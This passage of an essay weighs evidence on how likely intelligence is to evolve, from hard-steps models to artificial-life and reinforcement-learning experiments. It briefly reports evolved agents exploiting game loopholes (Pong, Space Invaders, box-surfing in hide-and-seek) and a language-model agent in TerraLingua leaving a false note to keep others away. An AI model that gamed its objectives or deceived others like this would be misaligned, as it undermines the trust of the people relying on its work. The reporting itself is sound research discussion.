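The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many unlikely paths can together make an outcome likely. Mayr's figure is also a poor measure of how often evolution had an opportunity to produce intelligence. Most of those species were nowhere near having a large brain, and related species share most of their history, so they are not independent trials.

The astronomer Charles Lineweaver uses a better unit, the isolated continent. Continents that drifted apart were something like separate experiments, and Australia and South America each had their own mammals for tens of millions of years without producing a technological species. This counts strongly against the idea that such a species reliably appears wherever there are mammals and enough time, but less strongly against the idea that one appears fairly often. If the chance on each isolated continent were one in five, there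 would still be about a 41 per cent chance that none appeared on any of four continents (0.8⁴).

One reply is that the first technological species may prevent a second from evolving. Humans have filled the role of dominant tool user, driven many large animals to extinction, and outlived every other hominin. If this is typical, most civilizations will find no equals on their own planet, even where intelligence evolves easily. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence might even have evolved several times among the hominins before our species eliminated the rest.

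This explains why no other species is building rockets now, but not why none did before us. People reached Australia only about 50,000 years ago, so they can't have stopped marsupials from inventing agriculture during the tens of millions of years before that. Other hominins are not very independent examples of intelligence evolving. Neanderthals had large brains and made sophisticated tools, but they inherited much of this from an ancestor they shared with us.

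### What our own existence shows

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, so our own intelligence doesn't show how often that happens. This observation selection effect does not apply to echolocation, because people could have existed without it. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Finding bats on ours then makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is useful evidence for the same reason, since neither is an ancestor of ours.

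Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence of how often intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

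According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers (your "reference class"), such as everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A random person is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but has a 1 in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. If you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads becomes 1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

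Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Tails would create 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. But your low room number is 100 times as likely under heads as under tails, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is one half.

The same disagreement arises about evolution. Suppose a million planets have life. In the easy case, one in ten of them produces a civilization, which makes 100,000 civilizations. In the hard case, only one in 100,000 does, which makes ten. Suppose we initially think the two cases equally likely. In either case, every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so self-sampling leaves the probabilities equal if the reference class is all civilizations. Under self-indication, the easy case becomes 10,000 times as likely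 as the hard case because it contains 10,000 times as many civilizations.

Self-indication can outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom consider an extreme hard case in which intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They calculate that supporters of self-indication should still confidently bet on the easy case even if all other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable. Self-indication favours an intermediate difficulty over the fastest possible evolution, because if civilizations usually appeared within a few million years, few would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. It also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to an infinite number of observers like us must become certain that they exist. This seems a good reason not to rely on self-indication alone, but every rival principle has problems too, and self-sampling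 gives different answers for different reference classes.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes another objection, which the physicist Daniel Whitmire raised about the origin of life. Whitmire argues that we should treat life on Earth like any other known evidence and ask how likely it was before it happened. It was more likely if life starts easily, so the fact that it happened favours that hypothesis. The same reasoning would apply to intelligence. The argument would clearly work if someone had picked out Earth before life began there. But we pick out Earth because we live here, and with enough planets, someone would be asking this question on one of them whether life and intelligence arise easily or rarely.

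### Carter's coincidence

The timing of our arrival is also evidence. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time evolution took to produce intelligence is about the same as the total time available. He assumed that life could last as long as the Sun, around 10 billion years in all, but the newer estimate above makes the two periods even closer.

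Carter saw no reason why the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. It could be a million years or a trillion trillion years. If it were much shorter than the time available, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and people on the lucky few that did so in time would see a history like ours. Carter concluded that the average is probably much longer than the time available, and therefore that intelligent life is rare.

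The premise that unrelated timescales seldom coincide is reasonable in general. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) supports it by comparing the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the Earth's one-year orbit. Only 38 of them, or 1.3 per cent, are within a factor of ten of a year. But this shows only that independent timescales seldom coincide, and the time evolution takes may depend on how the planet changes.

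Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the period for which a planet is habitable. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, illustrates such steps with an example that Shulman and Bostrom reproduce. Each person has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by blind trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about the people who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times, sorted from shortest to longest, might be about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks are recognizable, but the other three took about equally long, even though their average times differ widely.

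The three times are similar because someone guessing at a hard lock has nearly the same tiny chance of opening it in every minute of the hour. With a harder lock, fewer people succeed, but those who do take about as long. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. Similarly, complex cells took a billion years or more to appear on Earth, but we cannot tell from this whether they usually take ten billion years or a billion billion.

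The time left over is more informative. Suppose intelligence needs *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each with a small, constant chance per year. Doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one step, quadruples the chance of completing two, and multiplies the chance of completing all *n* by 2ⁿ. Among planets that complete all the steps within a habitable period *T*, the share that do so by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

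Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has 1.1 billion habitable years left, so *T* is 5.6 billion years. If there are seven hard steps, the chance of arriving as early as we did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that Hanson calculated. One hard step would give 80 per cent, three would give 52 per cent and 12 would give 7 per cent. A hundred would give less than one in a billion, because nearly every successful planet would complete the steps just before it became uninhabitable.

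The average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1), which equals 1.1 billion years when *n* is about four. Watson (2008) also gives four as the best guess. Given this timing, evolution can't have needed hundreds of lucky breaks that would each normally take longer than the planet lasts, but it could have needed a few so unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy.

The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps were recent. If the last of seven happened recently, each of the other six was equally likely to happen at any point in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them also happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 0.006/4.5, or 1 in 125. For the roughly 70 million years since early primates, it is about 9 per cent. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, likewise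 thinks that more than one hard step since the first primates is unlikely.

For the 560 million years since our last common ancestor with octopuses, the chance is about 55 per cent, so the timing alone is easily compatible with a hard step between worms and apes. Octopuses and crows provide some evidence against such a step, because they evolved much of the same intelligence independently.

Catastrophes could weaken these limits. If an asteroid can undo a transition by killing every species that has made it, planets where the steps happen in quick succession are more likely to complete them all. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include such setbacks. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, since a longer period also gives the steps more chances to happen.

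### How rare would that make us?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They estimated the average waiting time for each of four transitions, rather than assuming that the transitions were hard: the origin of life, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They began with almost no opinion about these waiting times, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on dates from the fossil record and corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all four transitions happened.

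Before the update, there was an 18 per cent probability that waiting times were short enough to give a planet like Earth more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. After the update, that probability was 0.03 per cent, and there was about an 89 per cent probability that waiting times were long enough to make the chance lower than 1 in 10²⁴, which is roughly one over the number of stars in the observable universe.

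These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The fossil dates are good evidence against very short waiting times, since a transition that usually takes a million years is unlikely to have taken a billion. But they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of 10¹⁹ years, as with Hanson's locks. The final probability of extremely long waits therefore depends on the probability they were given at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that they would have to assume that no transition takes more than about 16 billion years on average to end up with even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of evolving. They consider such a limit unreasonable given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

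The calculation also provides little evidence about brains in particular. In the model, the wait for intelligence begins with sexual reproduction, at least 1.2 billion years ago, so it includes the evolution of animals, nervous systems, vertebrates and primates. Some of these may have been slow for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A second independent example of a transition would rule out extremely long waits for it, and much of the path from simple nervous systems to tool use evolved independently more than once.

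Red dwarf stars provide a possible test. They can last about a trillion years, so a planet orbiting one might have 200 times as long as Earth to produce intelligence. With two hard steps, this would multiply its chance of doing so by 200², or 40,000. Red dwarfs are also much more common than stars like the Sun. If their planets were as suitable for life as ours, nearly all civilizations should live around red dwarfs. Since we orbit the Sun instead, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that red dwarf planets are more than 10,000 times less suitable than Earth.

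### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues argue in a February 2025 *Science Advances* paper that there may be no hard steps. They offer two explanations for why a fairly likely transition might seem to have happened only once.

The other examples may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic organelles by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar within the last 140 million years. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have over 500,000. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

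Or the first origin of life may have prevented later ones. Once life had spread across the Earth, it could eat or outcompete any new life that was starting. Later it filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had started. This resembles the argument that people prevent a second technological species from evolving, but it is more convincing here because microbes have occupied the whole planet for billions of years, and people have done so only very recently.

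Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago. By this account, Carter started counting too early, because humans could not have breathed the air for the first 91 per cent of Earth's history.

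If the window for human evolution opened 400 million years ago and closes 1.1 billion years from now, humans arrived 27 per cent of the way through it. The formula for hard steps gives a 27 per cent chance of arriving that early if one hard step remained when the window opened, 7 per cent if two did and 2 per cent if three did. So if oxygen caused most of the delay, it is less plausible that many hard steps separated early land animals from people. But one hard step is still quite possible, and Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved Carter's model.

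They also need oxygen to rise predictably. In some models it does so on any planet like Earth once photosynthesis has begun, given enough time. If the rise was a fluke, the luck would lie in geology instead of biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their calculation in which the last two transitions could not happen before oxygen and land vertebrates appeared. They still found a probability of more than 60 per cent that waiting times are long enough to make intelligence less likely than one in a trillion. But they assumed the same extremely long upper limit on waiting times as before, so this is weak evidence against the oxygen explanation.

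Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replies that any one transition may well have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but that Mills and colleagues leave two facts unexplained. One is that we see no other civilizations in the sky. Hanson estimates that life which spreads visibly through space appears only about once per million galaxies, so something must make it extremely rare. If no earlier step is hard, the obstacle must either be a chance event that a planet gets only one try at or still lie ahead of us. Mills and colleagues point out that people have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signals. That is a good explanation for the lack of radio messages, but a weaker one for the lack of any civilization large enough to see from far away.

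The other fact is that the gaps between major transitions in Earth's history are similar in length to one another and to the time Earth will remain habitable. Carter's model predicts this similarity, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. The most popular list of candidate transitions is life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues put the shortest gap at 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion.

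But hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. If five of them fall at random in 5.6 billion years, the chance that all four gaps between them last at least half a billion years is (1 − 2/5.6)⁵, or about 11 per cent. The history is therefore somewhat more regular than we would expect from Carter's model, possibly because the people who drew up the lists preferred well-spaced events, since even spacing had become one of the criteria for a hard step. The even spacing is therefore weak evidence for hard steps, and the absence of visible alien civilizations is the stronger part of Hanson's reply.

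Telescope observations may eventually help settle this. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step, many of those planets should have little or no oxygen.

### From worms to crows, and from apes to people

The most repeatable part of the evolution of intelligence seems to be the path from a simple nervous system to flexible learning and tool use. Molluscs, birds and several groups of mammals evolved much of this separately, in at most a few hundred million years. A similar planet with similar worms would probably produce something like a crow or an octopus, unless those worms already had a very unusual kind of neuron.

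Only the human lineage is known to have gone from intelligence like that of crows and octopuses to language and technology. Shulman gives three possible readings. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such animals. There may be a hard step between them and us. Or the hard step may have come much earlier, if our common ancestor with them happened to have a nervous system that evolution could keep improving. Crows and octopuses fit all three readings, since they show only that evolution can produce their level of intelligence.

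Language is the most common candidate for a late hard step, if there was one. Carter listed only two hard steps, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Some linguists think that language depends on a single operation that combines two items into one and can then combine the result with further items. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if this ability required a particular set of mutations that were useless separately, it would almost never evolve. Twenty such mutations, each with an even chance of being present, would occur together in about one individual in a million, and 80 in about one in 10²⁴. Other researchers think that language improved gradually, like the eye, with each stage useful to its speakers, so it would not have needed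 such a coincidence.

Most components of human intelligence, including tool use, communication and learning from others, have precursors in other animals, so the last stage of its evolution may have consisted mainly of improving and combining them. This makes it less plausible that the last stage required an extremely unlikely step, but does not rule it out, because a combination can be rare even when its components are common. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of these components but have not developed a language or learned to make fire in the 6 million years since their ancestors separated from ours.

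## Has selection by survival and reproduction alone produced intelligence in a computer?

Programmers can't rerun the past 6 million years of ape evolution, but they can fill a computer with simple programs that copy themselves and see what evolves. Such programs have evolved parasitism, foraging, regular trips between food and water, and some restraint in eating. They have not evolved anything close to general intelligence, and most populations stop producing new behaviour fairly early.

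### Three kinds of experiment

In a *fitness-free* simulation, agents gather resources, copy themselves with random errors, and die, and the program doesn't score or rank them. They still have fitness in the biological sense, because some leave more descendants than others. In *scored evolution*, the program scores agents on a task and breeds from those that perform best. In *reinforcement learning*, agents don't need to reproduce. Each one adjusts its behaviour during training to accumulate reward, a numerical signal that the programmer defines. Agents that train against each other can create an autocurriculum, a series of new challenges that arise as their opponents improve.

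Only fitness-free simulations, which have no programmed score for success, directly test whether selection can produce intelligence with reproduction as its only criterion. When a programmer writes a score, any ability that evolves may owe more to the programmer's definition of success than to selection. Fitness-free simulations also depend on the programmer's choices, such as what the agents eat and what kills them.

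### Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra around 1990. It began with one program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing except copy itself into free memory. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and when memory filled up, the system deleted mostly the oldest programs. Shorter programs copied themselves faster and became more common. Some programs, 45 instructions long, had lost the code for copying and ran their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved resistance to these parasites. According to *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021), tens of thousands of different programs emerged from the single ancestor.

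Tierra produced an arms race without scoring its programs. But their environment consisted only of memory and one another's code, and the parasites succeeded by becoming simpler.

Avida, a later system that builds on Tierra, gives programs a second way to copy themselves faster. Each program receives numbers as input and earns extra processor time if it outputs the result of certain logical operations. Avida therefore combines self-copying with scoring, because the experimenters choose which operations earn time.

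Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), used Avida to study how a complicated ability can evolve. The hardest operation they rewarded was comparing two numbers bit by bit to see where they matched. This ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned processor time, but in none of 50 when only the hardest one did. The result supports the step in the argument that requires each small improvement to give a reproductive advantage, although the requirement doesn't hold strictly, because some mutations that were harmful when they appeared later helped produce the ability.

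Avida programs have also evolved a simple form of learning. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) started with an ancestor that could neither move nor learn, and placed its descendants on trails of nutrients with signals that showed which way to turn. On some trails, the meaning of the signals varied between generations but stayed the same throughout an organism's life. Theory predicts that learning beats instinct under these conditions, and learning did evolve there. Michigan State University's *Evolution of learning is key to better artificial intelligence* reports that an organism that made a wrong turn would correct itself, connect the signal with the right direction, and finish the trail without further mistakes. Some could relearn when the experimenters switched the signals halfway.

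Pontes and colleagues found that reflexes had to evolve before learning could, so the organisms needed some signals whose meaning stayed the same across generations. The organisms also evolved an internal value system that reinforced successful behaviour. The result is important because nobody programmed either the learning or the signal that drives it. But how much an organism reproduced depended on a score for how well it followed a trail. The learning ability was also narrow and did not evolve reliably. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), who used Avida to study which earlier mutations make learning likely, call learning a rare but evolvable trait.

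### Life and death in Atari games

Schmidgall and Hays asked whether survival could replace the scores researchers normally use to train agents on video games and simulated robots. Their organisms were neural networks with 32 internal neurons, living in a row of cells. At every time step, each organism had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell was empty. An organism that lived ten times as long therefore had about ten times as many chances to reproduce. Each organism also played its own copy of a game, and died if it failed in a way the researchers had specified.

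The simplest game was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. The first 200 organisms survived for about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells. Evolution in this world then stopped, because no organism died and no cell became free.

The organisms were good at exploiting loopholes. In the tennis-like game Pong, an organism died when its opponent scored, and the population evolved to leave the paddle in a position where the opponent would return the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, where the game ends when the player destroys the last alien, organisms killed every alien but one and then dodged its shots. In one version of a boxing game, a single punch from the opponent was fatal. Organisms evolved to stand in a corner punching constantly, which made the opponent walk up,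 retreat and come back without throwing a punch.

Schmidgall and Hays got more useful behaviour by adding hunger. When Pong players had to score regularly to stay alive, they found a position from which they occasionally scored and never lost a point. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms that did not need to eat drove around aimlessly and avoided other tanks. When organisms could eat only by destroying tanks, they destroyed a median of 102 per five-life game, comparable to many of the best results then on record. A simulated robot that got energy by moving forward learned to run about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning. The slowest of these experiments took about a day on a single processor core.

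This shows that selection for survival can train small networks quickly. It is weaker evidence that survival alone leads to intelligence, because hunger and death largely served as a score. The organisms fought tanks because the researchers had made tanks the only food. Since each population played only one game, a general problem solver would have had no advantage over a specialist.

Chance was also a problem, as it is in nature. Populations of two-legged robots whose movements included some randomness repeatedly evolved longer lives and then crashed, sometimes to extinction. Each organism had only one life, so one with a good network could die early by bad luck, and its mutated offspring were mostly worse. The populations became stable when Schmidgall and Hays let only 10 per cent of offspring mutate and allowed offspring to occupy any free cell.

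### Foragers that leave some food

A shared world makes the experiment more like nature, because organisms compete for the same food and change their surroundings. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) put thousands of agents on a 200-by-400 grid and ran the simulation for a million time steps without restarting the world or the population. Food grew back faster where there was more food nearby, so agents that ate everything in a patch destroyed it. Agents reproduced if they kept their energy above a threshold for long enough, and died if it fell too low. Their neural networks had memory, which let the agents adapt during their lives.

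Early on, food was plentiful and agents moved around a lot. Their numbers then grew until they had eaten most of the food, and the amounts of food and agents cycled like those of prey and predators. After about 200,000 steps, two ways of life coexisted. Some agents travelled long distances, mostly in straight lines, and ate whatever they came across. Others stayed near a patch and ate little, so the food kept spreading.

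Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved agents, each alone, in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them ate less eagerly when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the researchers allowed reproduction, so that newcomers appeared, the agents ate more, but after a while they slowed down again and spread out.

Restraint evolved here without a score, even though each agent could gain by taking more. This may be because offspring appear next to their parents, so the food a parent leaves may feed its own descendants, but Hamon and colleagues have not tested that explanation. The behaviour also doesn't require understanding shared resources, since a network that eats less when it sees a lot of food would act the same way. Three of the five populations collapsed, and most of the analysis concerns only one of the two that survived.

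### Sixty thousand agents

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger worlds help. The largest world had over a million cells and populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers. Agents needed water, energy and "biomass", the material for building offspring. Total biomass never changed, and agents left theirs where they died. Most simulations ran for two million time steps.

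In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents that could sense only their own bodies and the cell they stood in usually did badly. They multiplied in the water, but some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died of thirst. In one typical run, these deaths gradually moved nearly all the biomass onto land. The population in the water shrank for lack of biomass, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

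Some agents with a compass solved the same problem. Around step 150,000 of a typical run, they began to walk inland, collect the biomass that earlier agents had left behind, and return to the sea. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. In the largest world, such trips evolved in all four runs with a compass and in one of the four without it. They also evolved in every run with a compass on grids of 256 by 256 and 512 by 512 cells, but less reliably on smaller grids, where populations were more likely to die out.

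In an all-water world, agents that could see the cells around them moved less, ate more, and supported larger and steadier populations than blind agents did. They rarely attacked other agents, but about three quarters of their attacks killed. An attacker can eat the resources a dead agent leaves in its cell, which is a simple form of predation.

These agents could not have evolved learning, because their networks had no memory. A compass and a few reflexes are enough for the trips inland, since walking in a fixed direction always leads back to the sea. Agents did less well around a lake or a channel, where no such simple rule works. At a lake, two of four populations with a compass evolved to make the trips, and the other two died out. After clearing the land, the typical beach population changed little and spent the remaining 1.8 million steps mostly clustered around the edges of the map.

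### A ceiling on complexity

Researchers call evolution *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and more complex forms. Life on Earth seems to have done this for billions of years. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) tests whether a simulation can do the same without a fitness score.

In the first experiment, 512 agents evolved for 10,000 generations. Larger genomes needed more energy, and the program rejected agents that exceeded its physical limits. Sharma counted a population as active if at least a tenth of changes to the genome lasted more than 500 generations. By this measure, 7 of 12 populations stayed active after the score was gone, a better result than four alternative methods produced. But in all seven, the complexity of behaviour stopped rising at about the same level.

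The populations also depended on two mechanisms. One loosened or tightened the physical limits to keep most agents viable, and the other brought back old genomes when variety fell. Without either one, over 90 per cent of runs failed. The program also chose survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions. Sharma does not regard this as a fitness function because the program never combines the three into one number. It still looks a lot like a three-part score, so even these populations did not evolve by survival and reproduction alone.

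Sharma then let agents change their surroundings by secreting a chemical that outlasted them. In ten runs secretion released the chemical, and in ten control runs it used the same energy but released nothing, so any difference between the groups would come from the chemical itself. Complexity did not grow in either group over 50,000 generations, and the agents' behavior was equally simple in both. Letting agents modify their world doesn't select for anything new if they have no reason to respond to the modifications.

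A companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), suggests that the form of the genome caused the ceiling. The early genomes were strings of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Sharma replaced them with small networks that could gain nodes by mutation and generated the agent's behaviour indirectly. The program also protected unusual designs from immediate competition with established ones. In a later version, where the environments also evolved, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. In a rerun that capped them at 52 nodes, progress stopped at generation 1,200.

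This is probably the most direct evidence on why such systems stall, but it is preliminary. The tests of the larger networks all used one random seed, so they cover a single history. Performance also stayed stable when Sharma removed up to 80 per cent of the connections, and collapsed at 90 per cent. Sharma thinks this shows that the network spreads its functions over many connections, but it also means that most of them were not necessary. Agents in Genesis could only move, secrete or do nothing. On a measure of how much they varied these actions, the larger networks scored 0.301 and the fixed ones 0.073, out of a maximum of about 1.10 (ln 3).

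### What a reward adds

The systems whose strategies have escalated furthest use reinforcement learning. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) connected reinforcement learning to natural selection by making reproduction the reward. At each time step, an agent receives one point for itself and up to one point for each other living agent, in proportion to the genes they share. If an agent has 32 genes and the only others alive are a child that shares 16 and a stranger that shares 2, its reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.0625 = 1.5625. When the agent dies, it gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will live on, with less weight on the distant future.

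Abrantes and colleagues trained five families of identical agents on a small grid with food. The families went through four periods:

1. Agents learned to survive and attacked everyone they met.
2. They gathered enough food to reproduce, but as families grew, relatives met more often and killed one another.
3. They learned to spare relatives, and lived longer than at any other time.
4. Old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. Lifespans fell, but the population grew.

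The networks learned this behaviour without mutation or selection, although it looks like the altruism towards relatives that natural selection can favour. They calculated how to get more reward, and their input included a number for how closely they were related to each neighbour. The study shows which behaviour a reward for copying genes favours in this world, and that learning can find it. Families trained by an evolutionary algorithm, with family size as the score, died out quickly when the researchers put them in the same world as the reinforcement learners.

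A more famous experiment used a reward that had nothing to do with reproduction. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders gained a point at each step if the seekers saw none of them and lost one otherwise, and for seekers it was the reverse. Hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Nobody rewarded the use of tools, but strategies changed in six stages:

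1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. Hiders built shelters out of boxes and walls.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. Hiders moved the ramps away and locked them in place before building a shelter.
5. Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" on it to the shelter, which a quirk of the simulated physics allowed.
6. Hiders locked the boxes too.

With the standard settings, the agents took about 132 million episodes, each a game of 240 steps, to reach the fourth stage. The last two stages took several hundred million. The experiment is good evidence that competition can lead agents with a simple objective to develop a series of new skills. It doesn't show that reproduction would have done the same, and all the skills involved the boxes, ramps and walls that the researchers had supplied.

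The number of steps alone doesn't explain why hide-and-seek went further than the fitness-free worlds. Its 132 million games contained about 32 billion steps. If six agents took part in each game, that is at most 190 billion steps of individual experience. If 60,000 agents had lived in Bejjani and colleagues' world for all two million steps, they would have had 120 billion. The hide-and-seek agents used their experience more efficiently. Reinforcement learning can adjust a network after every batch of games, according to which actions led to more reward. Selection acts only through births and deaths, so an agent that makes a thousand good decisions and one fatal mistake passes on nothing about the good ones after it dies.

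### Societies of language models

Since at least 2023, some researchers have populated artificial worlds with language models, which avoids having to evolve capable minds. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world in which 20 agents, all using the same language model, search for food, exchange messages, reproduce and die after at most 100 time steps. Agents can also leave written notes for others. Offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with small mutations, but the model that determines their decisions never changes.

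The agents shared energy, divided up work, wrote rules and disputed them. One left a note claiming that food was scarce in the south, to keep others away from its route. In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, and each agent produced about five notes or other written objects. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote nearly twice as much but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after 108 steps on average. When agents couldn't read what others had written, populations lasted longer but aggression was highest.

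*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six language-model agents access to the internet and a budget that paid for their thinking. An agent died if it ran out of money. Over about twelve weeks, the agents developed different interests, warned one another about scams, and published essays, music and games. But none earned enough to survive, so the researchers kept them alive with an allowance of $15 a day. The first money any of them earned independently was $5, for a book of essays. The agents do not reproduce, so natural selection played no part in what they did.

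Neither experiment provides much evidence about where intelligence comes from, because the agents started with abilities their models had learned from human text. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the models already contain a lot of knowledge about causes, conventions and behaviour. Training on human preferences probably also explains some of the cooperation in *TerraLingua*. Both are better evidence of how capable agents behave when they need to survive. In *OpenLife*, the agents were good at solving problems they were given, but much worse at finding the problems whose solutions would keep them alive.

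### Why the fitness-free worlds stall

One explanation is that the worlds are too simple, which is clearly true of some. Once an organism can keep a pole balanced indefinitely, it has no further problem to solve. *TerraLingua* likewise attributes the stalling of older artificial-life systems to "thin" worlds that leave little room for change to accumulate. But adding features is not enough, as Sharma's chemical shows. Lenski and colleagues' populations advanced because they faced a series of problems, each worth solving and each providing parts for the next, while a beach with only one kind of trip to discover lacks such a series.

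Populations may also be too small. In Bejjani and colleagues' experiments, larger worlds had fewer extinctions and evolved trips inland more reliably. But populations on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells mostly used the same strategies as those on a grid of 256 by 256, despite having 16 times the area. This suggests that size makes a discovery more reliable without necessarily leading to further discoveries, though the range of sizes was tiny by biological standards.

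Time and population size are partly interchangeable. Suppose one birth in 10 million produces a mutation that gives a 1 per cent advantage, and such a mutation has a 2 per cent chance of escaping early extinction. A mutation that escapes would take nearly a million generations on average to appear in a population of 512, but about 8,300 in a population of 60,000. The 50,000 generations in which Sharma's populations stayed flat could therefore have been too few for a successful mutation to appear.

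More agents or more generations won't help, however, if the genome can't express the improvement. Bejjani and colleagues' agents couldn't evolve memory, because mutations could change the strengths of their connections but not add a memory. The first version of Genesis probably had a similar limit. Such limits can't be the whole explanation, since Hamon and colleagues' agents had memory and still evolved only modest foraging strategies.

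Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time and watching what happens after progress has stopped:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| World too simple | Add linked problems, each useful to solve | The same kind of network evolves new skills |
| Population too small | Enlarge the world and population together | New skills appear that small populations never reach, even in much longer runs |
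| Genome too limited | Let networks gain parts, including memory | Progress resumes in many separate runs, and stops again under a cap |
| Too little time | Run the original system much longer | Further skills appear after long pauses |

Several causes may be present at once, in which case removing one would change nothing. For example, a growing genome is useless in a world with nothing left to discover, and agents can't benefit from a rich world if they can't evolve a way to deal with it. Testing combinations would therefore be better. Two versions of each of the four conditions make 16 combinations, or 160 runs if each is run ten times. Bejjani and colleagues' largest runs took about ten hours on a single graphics processor, so this experiment is practical unless the longer runs have to be far longer.

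Researchers would also need to test whether the evolved skills are general by moving agents into worlds with problems that none of their ancestors faced. Hamon and colleagues came closest when they moved evolved foragers into small test worlds, but those worlds contained the same food and required the same skill. If a population evolved without a score and its members could then learn several unrelated tasks within their lifetimes, that would be much better evidence that reproduction can produce general intelligence in a computer.

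## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

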